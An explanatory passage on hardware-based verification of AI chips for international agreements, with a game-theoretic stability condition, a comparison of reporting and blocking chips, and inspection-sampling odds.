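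In *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the monitoring into the chips. A separate processor in a tamper-resistant case would confirm particular facts about a chip's work without revealing the rest. If the two powers don't trust each other's designs, each could supply one of two such processors, and the device would lock when their outputs differed.

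They also ask whether an agreement based on these chips would be stable. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 and winning a race be worth V. If r is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first country to defect wins, neither country wants to defect when

V·(1 − r)·q < 1.

With V = 1.5 and a catastrophe risk of r = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. If V rises to 2, the limit falls to 0.56, though a catastrophe risk of one third would raise it to 0.75. Fast detection keeps q close to one half because the other country can start racing almost immediately.

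The formula somewhat overstates how easy stability is to achieve, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on q in the first example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

The chips could either report violations or block them. Aarne and Petrie expect blocking to be less stable in most cases. A country that secretly found a way around the restrictions could use its chips freely while its rival's remained locked, and might gain a long lead before the rival could respond. If the chips only report, the rival can abandon the agreement at once. But reporting alone would leave both countries with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could start a very fast race.

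The hardware also needs inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, about twice the 32% that deters a breakout in Gan's example, but only a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. Training a forbidden model would require many sabotaged devices, but copying an existing model out of the protected system might require only one.
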